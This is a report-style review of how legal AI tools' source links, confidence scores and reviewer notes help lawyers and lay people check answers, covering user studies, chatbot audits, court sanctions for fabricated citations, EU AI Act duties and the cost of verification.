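For a rough estimate, suppose a fifth of answers have an important omission and a legal critic performs as well as the single-prompt method Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes. The critic would flag 36.9% of the answers with omissions and 6.2% of the others.

| What the score measures | Chance of an omission before the critic runs | If the critic raises a note | If it raises none |
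|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the answer says | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Omissions too, and it is well calibrated at 94% | 6% | 28% | 4% |

The note in the second row is probably false, but a 28% chance that the answer misstates an appeal deadline is too high to ignore, because checking takes a few minutes and a mistake could end the case. A less serious note with the same odds might not be worth an interruption.

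The column for answers without a note shows that, if the score ignores omissions, about one in seven of these answers still leaves something out. A green tick would therefore be misleading. The display could instead list what the software checked, such as the parties, the court and the date of judgment.

When a serious note appears, the system could look up the missing rule and use it to answer again. If a source supports the new answer, the display should show that answer and the reason for the change. The system shouldn't rewrite an answer based only on the critic's note, since a mistaken note could lead it to replace a correct deadline with a wrong one.

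If the conflict remains, the note should appear next to the disputed claim, and the display should either remove the 94% confidence score or state that it doesn't cover the issue in the note. The reader also needs to know which fact would settle the question. For example, the display could read: "30 days if every party is private, 60 days if a federal agency is a party. Check the names on the judgment."

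The safest next step depends on the date. On day 10, the user can file within the 30 days and be on time under either rule. On day 40, the user can still appeal only if the 60-day rule applies, so the display should show that rule and the 30 June deadline first.

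## Whether people without a lawyer can use these features

A source link gives a lawyer and a lay reader the same document, but the lawyer knows how to check whether it supports the answer. Suppose a tenant in Ohio asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and the answer quotes a California trial court decision and links to it. The tenant can open the decision and confirm that it is real and contains the quoted sentence. A lawyer would also see that the decision doesn't bind an Ohio court, look for later cases that reject it, and compare its facts with the tenant's. The tenant may not know that these checks are needed.

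Confidence scores and reviewer notes are also hard to use without legal training. A lawyer who sees a score of 45% beside a deadline can look up the rule in a few minutes, but someone without that training may have no way to check it except by asking another chatbot. A note about contrary authority helps only a reader who can judge which authority prevails.

Lay readers know their own circumstances, but they may not know which facts matter legally. A person who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs can confirm who the opponent was without having heard of Rule 4, but may not know that the opponent's identity matters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reviews research on self-represented litigants. In one survey, American judges and court clerks reported that these litigants' court papers often omit material facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment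 with a mock online court, lay people reported legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers who had the same facts.

Most tests of legal AI don't measure this difficulty because experts have already organised the facts in the questions. Lou and Shin argue that the people whose questions are most likely to get wrong answers are also the least able to spot them.

### Willingness to act on AI advice

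*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people's reactions to legal advice from ChatGPT-4o and from lawyers in three experiments with 288 UK adults. The advice answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on Reddit posts. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice.

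| Experiment | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People slightly preferred the AI advice in both experiments when they didn't know who had written it. When they knew the source, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Labelling the advice as AI-written did not seem to put people off, and the advice scored slightly higher with the label than without it. A label alone may therefore do little to make lay readers careful.

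In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to come from a lawyer or an AI system. Given one text of each kind, they would have ranked the pair correctly about 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so the results don't show that people preferred worse advice. One pair of answers shows how hard it can be for a lay reader to choose between them. A homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence and its colour. ChatGPT cited two planning Acts and advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets the requirements of a 2015 order, which limits height but not colour or material. There could be exceptions for listed buildings, conservation areas and national parks. A link from ChatGPT's answer would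 have opened a real planning Act, but the answer did not mention the 2015 order.

It is unclear why people preferred the AI advice. It averaged 124 words, compared with 170 for the lawyers' advice, but was harder to read on a standard readability formula. Participants may have taken complicated wording as a sign of quality. Only three lawyers wrote the human advice, so their personal styles could also have affected the ratings.

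ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. Later research on newer chatbots covers different questions, namely whether people check the advice and what the chatbots tell them.

### How Reddit users check legal advice

For *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues collected Reddit posts dated January 2023 to January 2026 from three legal and three AI forums. A keyword search found 10,289 posts. A language model picked out those that seemed to describe using AI for a real legal matter, and two researchers reviewed its selections. After removing duplicates, they were left with 153 first-person accounts, with 5,341 replies.

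The researchers labelled each account for seven features, including the area of law, what the AI did, how the user checked its output and what happened afterwards. Two doctoral researchers in law independently relabelled a sample of 30. They agreed fairly well on how users had checked the output, but less well on the type of risk.

In only about 17% of the accounts, users described checking the AI advice independently, by consulting a professional, reading an official source or asking another chatbot. In about 20%, users asked the Reddit community to assess the advice before acting on it. Even if these two groups did not overlap, users reported neither step in more than 60% of the accounts.

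This is the main evidence that most people act on AI legal advice without verifying it, but it relies on what people chose to mention in their posts. Someone who phoned a court clerk and didn't mention it would count as not having checked. Owens and colleagues therefore treat the share of people who reported no checks as an upper limit on the share who made none. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit may also differ from those who use a chatbot privately.

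The checks people did report were often weak. Fifteen accounts described comparing several chatbots, and one user made the models "argue with each other". Like the repeated-answer checks described earlier, these comparisons miss any mistake the models share.

Asking Reddit has its own drawbacks, because a user who posts in the AI forums could easily get plenty of encouragement and little legal scrutiny. About 95% of the replies from people were in those forums, where supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones. In the AI forums, 11% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with about two-thirds in the legal forums.

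Some unchecked advice had serious consequences. One person nearly failed to serve a defendant with court papers because the AI had invented the court's address. A lay reader could have caught this error by looking at the court's website.

### What chatbots tell people

In most US states, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to someone's particular situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to test 23 models released between 2023 and 2026.

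The researchers based the test on 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence. The cases concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case, they wrote a description of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help the court had ruled unlawful. They ran every conversation three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses.

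A language model classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice. The other 41.6% include both refusals and general information, and the audit doesn't give a separate refusal rate. Rates for individual models ranged from 20.3% to 88.5%, and newer models were significantly more likely to give advice. The audit deliberately requested restricted help, so the overall figure doesn't show how often chatbots give legal advice in ordinary use.

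Changes in company policy may explain part of the trend. Anthropic's 2023 principles for its models discouraged specific legal advice, but the 2026 version dropped that restriction. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the policy change may not account for the whole gap.

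Chatbots suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses. Strong recommendations, such as "you should contact an attorney", appeared in 61.5%. Newer models made fewer referrals overall, but that trend could be due to chance. Referrals fell more clearly within conversations, becoming less common after the first response in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points. In one test conversation, the second message asks the chatbot to write the documents for a foreclosure case, when a referral could matter a great deal.

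#### What the lawyers found

Four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations in their own field. They mainly criticized the chatbots for failing to ask for important facts. For example, the chatbots didn't ask about possible neurological injuries after a car accident. One attorney said that clients tend to mention broken bones and whatever else seems most serious to them.

The chatbots also based their answers on the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney said a lawyer would first need to understand the homeowner's finances, because a short delay to allow a private sale might be more useful than a court fight.

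Source links would not reveal either failing. A chatbot can describe bankruptcy law accurately, with a source link for every sentence, and still recommend a poor choice for the person asking. Forty conversations are too few to show how common these failings are, but the attorneys found them in all three fields they reviewed.

### What legal experts and the public want

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, mostly practising attorneys, law professors and law students in the United States. The experts read realistic questions from lay people and chose from seven kinds of response, ranging from a content warning to a recommended course of action. They could also write their own.

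Most experts preferred responses that gave relevant information without a definite judgment. None chose the content warning alone, and few wanted the system to recommend actions. Many liked the idea of the system asking follow-up questions, as a lawyer does when first meeting a client. One expert, worried about a system giving advice on an incomplete account, said, "So many facts are missing." The experts also wanted systems to state their limits, avoid posing as human and show which sources they had relied on.

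The experts disagreed on how far a system should go in answering legal questions. Some opposed any use of AI for this purpose, and those who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers. They were also judging 2023 technology.

The preference for information over advice creates a problem for lay readers. "The limit is 30 days, or 60 if a federal agency is a party" is information, while "You have 60 days" applies the rule to a person and is closer to advice. The first version is safer for the provider, but a reader whose case involves the Department of Veterans Affairs has to work out whether it counts as a federal agency.

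Under one of Escher and colleagues' marking guides, based on an Ohio foreclosure case, a chatbot is giving legal advice if it provides specific authorities to support the user's claims. A strict reading of that rule would discourage the source links that the workshop experts wanted.

Members of the public have different priorities. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 German adults in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read about a tenant and landlord who used AI to learn their rights, then described the risks and benefits in their own words.

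For legal consultations, respondents worried most often about AI errors, followed by gaps in the system's legal knowledge and the lack of a human element. The benefits they mentioned most were help with procedures and documents, saved time and lower costs. Some wanted lawyers to supervise the system or a person to check its answers before use. Others called for clear rules or public training in AI. The survey had no questions about source links, confidence scores or reviewer notes, so it doesn't show which of these features people would prefer.

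### Four ways to help a lay reader

The table compares four approaches for someone who says only that they lost a federal civil case and want to know the appeal deadline. They don't mention that the opponent was the Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Approach | What the person might see | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language display | The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 if a federal agency was a party. | The person may not realise that the exception applies. |
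| Question about missing facts | Was anyone on the other side part of the federal government? | The system has to know about the exception in order to ask. |
| Referral | The number of a legal aid office, with advice to call today and have the judgment ready. | The office may be unable to help before the deadline. |
| Review by an adviser | An answer of 60 days, which an adviser has approved. | The adviser may miss the same exception. |

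Plain language takes little effort and helps people understand an answer, but understanding a wrong answer doesn't make it easier to reject. GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers the public's questions from UK government guidance, but it gives general guidance rather than legal advice. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the service's accuracy score rose from 76% to 90% and that 73% of surveyed users found it useful. Users said its links and step-by-step lists helped them decide what to do next. These results don't measure whether users noticed the wrong answers.

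A well-chosen question probably best suits what lay readers can do, because they can answer it with a fact they already know. But models don't reliably generate one before answering. Lou and Shin cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at withholding an answer when they should.

Asking users questions can also put them at risk. An attorney in the chatbot audit objected when a model asked an immigrant about visa overstays and arrests, because the chat lacked the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer. Experts in the 2023 workshops warned that a court could order an AI company to hand over chat records. A system should therefore ask only for facts that would change its answer, and explain why it needs them.

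A referral helps only if the person can get an appointment. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A general suggestion to see a lawyer does little for many of them. A referral that names a free service, gives the deadline and lists the papers to bring is more practical, though the chatbot audit did not test whether any kind of referral led people to contact a lawyer.

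#### Caddy at Citizens Advice

In the fourth approach, someone with relevant experience checks the answer before the member of the public hears it. Caddy was designed to work this way. It is an assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of British advice charities. The Incubator for AI, a UK government team, developed it with a local Citizens Advice organisation. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reports that Caddy was first introduced at two centres in Greater Manchester.

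A member of the public brings a problem to an adviser, who asks Caddy a question. Caddy searches its approved sources and drafts an answer with references. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the project's documentation, a supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser can see it. The adviser then uses the approved answer to help the client. The client doesn't have to judge the sources, and the adviser can ask about facts the client left out.

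In initial trial results, 80% of Caddy's responses were good enough to pass to advisers without changes. The other 20% best show why the review matters, although the figure doesn't separate legal errors from problems of wording or detail. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls and quotes a team member calling them "not perfect".

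*Frontline services*, a UK government web page, reports that Caddy halved response times in a randomised trial and doubled advisers' confidence in their answers. More than 40 local offices were using it, with 90% approval from advisers, and over 70 more were waiting for it. The government hopes to extend it to all 250 local offices.

These figures are encouraging on speed and acceptance, but greater confidence isn't evidence of greater accuracy. A better test would include some wrong drafts and count how many the supervisors stopped. Supervisors can also miss errors. In the default-judgment trial, law students may have followed up to half of the assistant's wrong recommendations.

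The amount of review may also have changed. The project documentation describes a supervisor checking every response, while *Frontline services* describes human checks "when needed". Selective review would save staff time, but the service would need a way to choose which answers to check. If it used confidence scores, an answer of 30 days with a high score could reach the adviser unchecked.

### Wider access or more unchecked advice

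The argument for giving these tools directly to the public is that many people have little help now, so an imperfect answer with a source and a clear next step may be better than none. Among the Reddit accounts with a definite result, favourable results outnumbered adverse ones by about 20 to 1. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that a tenant had written with AI. In the German survey, some respondents valued AI because it could help people who can't afford a lawyer.

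But the Reddit ratio is weak evidence of benefit, because people may be more likely to post about their successes. A person who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer might never learn why they lost. The letter to the landlord also shows that an AI-drafted document can work because it looks professional, whether or not the law in it is correct.

Critics argue that the tools shift checking from trained professionals to people who can't do it. A lawyer who gives bad advice can face a negligence claim or professional discipline, but someone who relies on a chatbot usually bears the loss alone. Owens and colleagues conclude that the burden falls on "those least equipped to bear it". Lou and Shin add that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, since a lawyer can supply the well-organised facts that a model needs. This is plausible, but they have not measured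 whether the gap is growing.

The Reddit accounts suggest that AI help doesn't remove the advantage of having a lawyer. Users reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes with an individual who had no lawyer, but in only 26% when the other individual had one. The groups were small, and disputes that involve lawyers may be harder to begin with.

How much a lay reader has to check also depends on the wording of the request on the screen. "Verify this information" could require them to find and interpret an unfamiliar rule, whereas they can answer "Was the Department of Veterans Affairs a party to your case?" by looking at the judgment. The system or an adviser still has to supply the correct law, but answering the specific question lets the reader catch advice that applies it to the wrong facts.

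## Review duties and the cost of checking

Anyone who signs a court paper is responsible for what it says, including a person without a lawyer who copied part of it from a chatbot. Courts and professional bodies have begun to explain how this responsibility applies when people use AI. Their rules differ in how much checking they require and which errors they mention, but most leave the checking to the user.

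### American rules

Most US states have based their rules of professional conduct on the model rules published by the American Bar Association (ABA). ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the model rules to generative AI. Browning and Brescia's course materials, *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, include the full text of the opinion.

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Tools built for law, or used only to generate ideas, may also need less checking. But the lawyer remains fully responsible for the work, however much they check.

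A small test can seem more reassuring than it is. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the tool's error rate could still be just under 10%, since a tool that gets one summary in ten wrong would pass that test about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Ruling out a rate above 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 summaries without an error.

The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting AI output to a court, a lawyer must review it and correct any misstatement of law or fact, any misleading argument and any "failure to include controlling legal authority".

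Checking with a second AI system can also create a confidentiality problem. Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the client's case into a tool that learns from its users' inputs. A lawyer who asks another chatbot to critique a draft could breach that duty.

New York's rule covers parties as well as lawyers. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules from 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows people to use AI in preparing court papers and says they should not have to disclose it. It also contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt. Where a court does so, every attorney or party who uses AI must:

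- understand the tool's capabilities and limitations
- carefully review the paper
- independently ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material"

Whoever signs a court paper certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not. A self-represented litigant therefore has the same duty as a lawyer, but usually has no citator or legal training. Even where a court has not adopted the model rule, older rules require the signer to certify that the paper contains no false material statement of fact or frivolous legal argument.

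The model rule mentions fabrication but not omission. A mistake like the 30-day appeal deadline, which rests on a real rule, could get through a review only for invented material. A broader local rule of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to review the material for completeness as well as accuracy.

Williams reports that New York's court staff have a separate interim policy, which calls general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. The court system's technology division approves tools for staff, but its approval means only that a tool is technically safe, not that it suits a particular legal task.

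### Whether software can do the checking

*Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes three American rulings from 2026 that suggest an automated check does not satisfy the duty of review.

The most detailed ruling is *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, from a federal court in Connecticut. A lawyer wrote a brief and then used three AI tools to improve it. Worried about invented cases, he ran every case through Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator. He did not adequately check the page numbers or quotations, and some of the quotations did not exist. The court held that a reasonable inquiry requires "more than reliance on an automated tool" and that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite. It fined him $3,500 and referred him to a disciplinary committee, although his honesty afterwards counted in his favour.

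In *Smith v. Polk Co.*, a lawyer relied on a LexisNexis program to verify citations, although a federal court in North Carolina had ordered that an attorney, or a paralegal working under one, do so. Her filings contained fabricated quotations. She denied that AI had produced them but could not explain where they came from. Because she had accepted responsibility, the court gave her only a warning. An Oregon appeals court wrote more bluntly that using AI to generate briefs and then merely cite-checking them "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law".

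None of these courts objected to the use of checking software as such. The *Barteca* lawyer could use his citator to check whether a case existed and was still good law, but he also needed to check whether it contained the quoted words. A link to the cited page would have made that second check quicker, though he would still have had to read the page.

Verma notes that recent cases suggest lawyers also have a duty to check their opponents' citations, which adds to their workload even if they never use AI themselves.

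### England and Wales

England's High Court said in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work. These sources include the official databases of legislation and judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

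A source link helps with this duty if it opens one of those sources, but a link to a blog post about a case does not help, even if the post is accurate. The penalties can be severe. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) mentions a UK judge's warning that lawyers who submit false AI-generated material might face criminal liability.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Its list of high-risk systems includes those meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and those meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. There are exceptions for some limited uses, such as narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk.

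A tool like the Default Assistant would probably count as a high-risk system if an EU court used it. The category does not cover a tool that a law firm uses to research a client's case or a chatbot that answers a tenant's question, although both could make the same mistakes.

The Act as adopted in 2024 sets these requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events while it operates, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
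- **Transparency.** The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations and help deployers interpret its output.
- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the requirements above. However, providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support AI literacy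 among their staff, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

### What each feature contributes

The table shows how far the three interface features could help someone meet these duties.

| Duty | Source link | Confidence score | Examiner-style note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in proportion to tool and task (Opinion 512) | Makes each check quicker | Could justify less checking, but only after tests on the same kind of task | Can show where to start |
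| Add missing controlling authority (Opinion 512) | Little help, because there is no statement to link | Little help if the score covers only what the answer says | Can name the authority, but the absence of a note proves nothing |
| Ensure that nothing is fabricated (Part 161 model rule) | Much help, if the user opens it | Little help, because an invented case can have a high score | Can flag a case that the software could not find |
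| Check against authoritative sources (*Ayinde*) | Much help, if it opens an official or reputable source | No help | Can say which point to look up |
| Oversee a high-risk system (EU AI Act) | Helps the overseer test a conclusion | Helps if well calibrated, but may encourage over-reliance | Can give a reason to override the output |

Source links are the most useful feature for finding fabricated material, and reviewer notes for finding omissions. The person who signs the advice remains responsible for it, even when all three features are used.

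### Duties without evidence

To check "in proportion", a lawyer has to know how often a tool fails at the task in hand. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, analysed the state's rules, policies, bar reports and training materials on AI, and argues that they require evidence nobody has collected. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and legal aid organisations are advised to measure error rates themselves. The New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent benchmarks are unavailable but still instructs lawyers to vet tools for reliability.

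A lawyer needs evidence of how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Williams finds that existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for particular products at particular times. A lawyer's own experience may not fill the gap, because a tool that summarises short documents well may do badly at drafting arguments from long ones, and vendors can change a model without changing its name.

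In Williams's view, legal institutions have responded by substituting procedure for evidence. They require training, written policies, pilot projects and human review, all of which are easy to document. A signature on a filing then shows that a review took place, but not that the review could have found the errors.

Williams points to electronic discovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit, as the one area with good evidence. Software sorts a fixed set of documents, people label a sample, and the parties can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Williams doubts that it would work for generative AI, because each generated document is unique and checking it can take as much work as writing it.

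That doubt is justified for open-ended research, but some uses of generative AI are more like electronic discovery. Worledge and colleagues could measure errors in the default-judgment trial because the files were closed and the questions fixed. Courts could gather similar evidence for other routine tasks before requiring staff to review AI output.

The EU's accuracy requirement would supply part of what Williams wants by making the provider, not the user, measure performance. But a court couldn't tell from a provider's accuracy figure how many of the remaining errors its staff would catch.

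#### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

Williams's main example of a failed procedure is a Mississippi contract dispute. Lawyers on both sides filed briefs containing invented cases, according to the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, dated 8 June 2026.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. She had attended several courses that covered AI. Her firm had bought research software designed for the states where it usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. She used it for the Mississippi case and checked nothing, and four invented citations reached the court in two filings. The lead lawyer on the other side, whose firm had no AI policy, filed two invented citations after using a drafting program.

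The court fined the city's lawyer $3,500 and the opposing lawyer $2,500, and barred both from appearing in the district for two years. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the filings. Neither local lawyer had checked the citations, and the court fined them $1,000 each. It removed all four lawyers from the case, having already cancelled the trial.

The city's lawyer argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were invented. The judge gave her no credit for this, agreeing with another court that such an outcome was a "stroke of pure luck".

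Williams criticizes the firm's policy for requiring lawyers to verify without specifying how much verification the tool and task needed. This fits one part of the case, because a policy that listed the states the software covered might have stopped the lawyer from using it. But she did no checking, so her mistake wasn't misjudging how much was enough. Looking up the four citations would have exposed them, even without data on error rates.

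One failure doesn't show that such policies are useless, because the errors a policy prevents don't appear in court records. Penalties don't always change behaviour. Two months after the hearing in *Withers*, the opposing lawyer filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case.

### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers must check everything an AI system writes, the checking may use up the time the system saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this happens often. Generative models have no built-in connection to the facts, and users can't see how they reach an answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court, so they must check the output by hand. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Austin (2026), in a summary also titled *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives the formula:

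Net value = efficiency gains − verification costs

LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI system does it quickly but cites 25 cases, and the lawyer has to confirm that each one exists and supports the point. LLRX suggests that this could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes per case. These figures are illustrative and were not measured.

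Checking also misses some errors. An extended version of the formula includes the harm they do:

Net gain = time saved − checking time − error probability × (1 − catch rate) × loss

The last term combines three things that Williams says nobody has measured together: how often the tool fails, how likely the user is to catch the failure, and how much harm an uncaught failure does. Every term is in minutes, so the loss is the time it would take to correct the error, or an equivalent value for harm that can't be undone.

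#### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI draft saves a lawyer 60 minutes and takes 45 minutes to check. One draft in ten contains a serious error, the lawyer catches 70% of these errors, and each one that gets through costs 600 minutes:

60 − 45 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) × 600 = 60 − 45 − 18 = −3

The lawyer would have done slightly better without the tool. Now suppose links to the exact passages cut the checking time to 25 minutes. If the lawyer still catches 70% of errors, the tool saves 17 minutes. The table shows what happens if the links also make the lawyer less careful.

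| Display | Checking time | Catch rate | Expected loss from missed errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 45 | 70% | 18 | −3 |
| Links | 25 | 70% | 18 | +17 |
| Links | 25 | 50% | 30 | +5 |
| Links | 25 | 30% | 42 | −7 |

With links, the tool stops saving time when the catch rate falls below about 42%. At about 37%, the lawyer loses 3 minutes overall, the same as without links. The lawyer may not notice this loss, because the 20 minutes saved on checking are obvious every day, while the extra missed errors appear later or not at all.

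Sources raised the catch rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which gives no sign of such a fall. But the rate reached only 32% with the best display. At that rate, the lawyer in this example would lose about six minutes per draft even with links, though a lawyer working in a familiar field should catch more errors.

The size of the loss matters even more. If a missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points is worth six minutes of checking. If the loss is 6,000 minutes, a modest figure for a lost appeal, the same increase is worth an hour. The lawyer with links would then need to catch about 94% of errors to break even. A feature that saves time on routine work could therefore be a poor choice for a filing deadline unless it also raises the catch rate.

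#### Who pays

The person who checks a draft may not be the one harmed by its errors. Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing a draft, but not for hours the tool saved. The client so pays for careful checking and also bears much of the harm when it misses an error. With a flat fee, the lawyer earns nothing extra for time spent checking and has more reason to cut it short.

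Sanctions shift some of the loss back to the lawyer. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because courts have raised the penalties for not checking. Hundreds of lawyers have been sanctioned anyway, so the threat doesn't deter everyone, and it works mainly for errors that judges can see. A lawyer has a strong incentive to look up each case name but a much weaker one to search for an exception that no one else may notice.

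### Avoiding the tools or making checks cheaper

Yuvaraj recommends that lawyers think hard about the downsides of AI, but doesn't say they should never use it. Part of the argument is that clients and courts need lawyers whose character makes them unwilling to risk saying anything false, and that taking shortcuts with AI conflicts with this.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) criticizes Yuvaraj's paper, but a British lawyer defends the paper in the comments and argues that the dangers of generative AI in legal research far outweigh its benefits. The commenter says that traditional research leads a lawyer to real cases, while a lawyer who uses AI can waste a long time looking for one that doesn't exist. The commenter also considers omissions as much of a burden as errors in the text.

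The critique replies that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and experts, and that editing a mediocre first draft is faster than starting with a blank page. It also argues that general chatbots are the wrong tools for legal research, so their failures are weak evidence about products built for it. Finally, it objects that Yuvaraj offers no timing data to show that checking AI research takes longer than checking research done by other means, though the critique offers none either.

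Its most useful point is that people make mistakes too. The worked example counts the expected loss from errors missed in the AI draft but assumes that work done by hand has none. At a 70% catch rate, 3% of AI drafts still contain a serious error after checking. If the lawyer's own work had serious errors just as often, the expected losses would cancel out, and the tool would save 15 minutes without source links and 35 with them.

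Yuvaraj's hypothesis that the burden of checking rises along with efficiency probably holds for some tasks and not others. The Default Assistant saved law students time even after checking, but the lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed said that tracing an AI answer to its sources could take longer than working by hand. The hypothesis seems least likely to hold where sources are few and easy to reach.

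A more ambitious way to reduce the work of checking is to automate it with fixed rules. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft legal claims and a separate program test them against law written in a formal language, much as software checks a mathematical proof. Only claims that passed would reach the user. For the appeal deadline, the program would need both time limits and the condition that determines which one applies. It could then reject an answer of 30 days, if someone had correctly recorded the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency. Someone would also have to translate the law into formal rules and keep them up to date, which is more realistic for deadlines than for standards such as "reasonable care".

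One option Williams lists for when full checking would cost too much is to split the task and use AI only for the parts that the lawyer can test. For an appeal, a lawyer could let the system draft the notice and list the filing steps, but work out the deadline directly from Rule 4. Reading the rule takes a few minutes, so AI would save little time there.

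## Records that let an auditor reconstruct an answer and its review

Suppose the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a legal aid office on 10 June 2026 whether they can still appeal. An adviser asks an AI system, approves its answer that the 30 days have run out, and passes it on. The person later learns that they had until 30 June. To find out what went wrong, an auditor needs to know what the system displayed and what the adviser did with it.

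Audits have different purposes, and each needs different data:

- **Reconstructing one disputed answer** takes the question, the sources the system found and the exact display.
- **Checking the review** takes a record of what the adviser opened, changed and approved.
- **Measuring the tool** takes the same data for many matters, plus an independent judgment of which answers were right.

A saved chat transcript would show the wrong deadline, but not whether the adviser had read the rule.

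### What the record holds

The table lists the fields that would cover all of these purposes, with the appeal deadline as the example.

| Field | What to store | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact words, uploaded files and earlier messages, with the time | Whether the adviser named the Department |
| Model and software | The model version and settings, and the versions of the search index and interface | Whether an update explains a different answer later |
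| Instructions | The text that the product added to the question before sending it to the model | Whether the product asked for a short answer without exceptions |
| Documents retrieved | Each passage, with its date, jurisdiction, citator status, time of retrieval and fingerprint (a code computed from the text) | Whether the search found the 60-day rule |
| Answer | The full text, including any versions the user replaced | What the system told the adviser |
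| Display | Links, support labels, scores and notes as they appeared, and which of them needed a click | Whether the adviser had a warning |
| Checking | Sources opened and notes opened or dismissed, with times | Whether the adviser opened the rule |
| Edits | The text before and after each change | What the adviser corrected |
| Approval | The reviewer's name and role, the time, the exact version approved and any later withdrawal | Who took responsibility, and for what |
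| Later corrections | Each error that came to light, who found it and when | Whether the score and the review were right |

An auditor can use these fields to locate the failure. If the search returned only Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the exception never reached the model. If it also returned Rule 4(a)(1)(B), the model received the exception but didn't apply it. If the adviser dismissed an on-screen note about federal agencies, the review failed too.

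*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) calls each document's date, jurisdiction and later history vital, and says that keeping this information up to date takes persistence and coordination.

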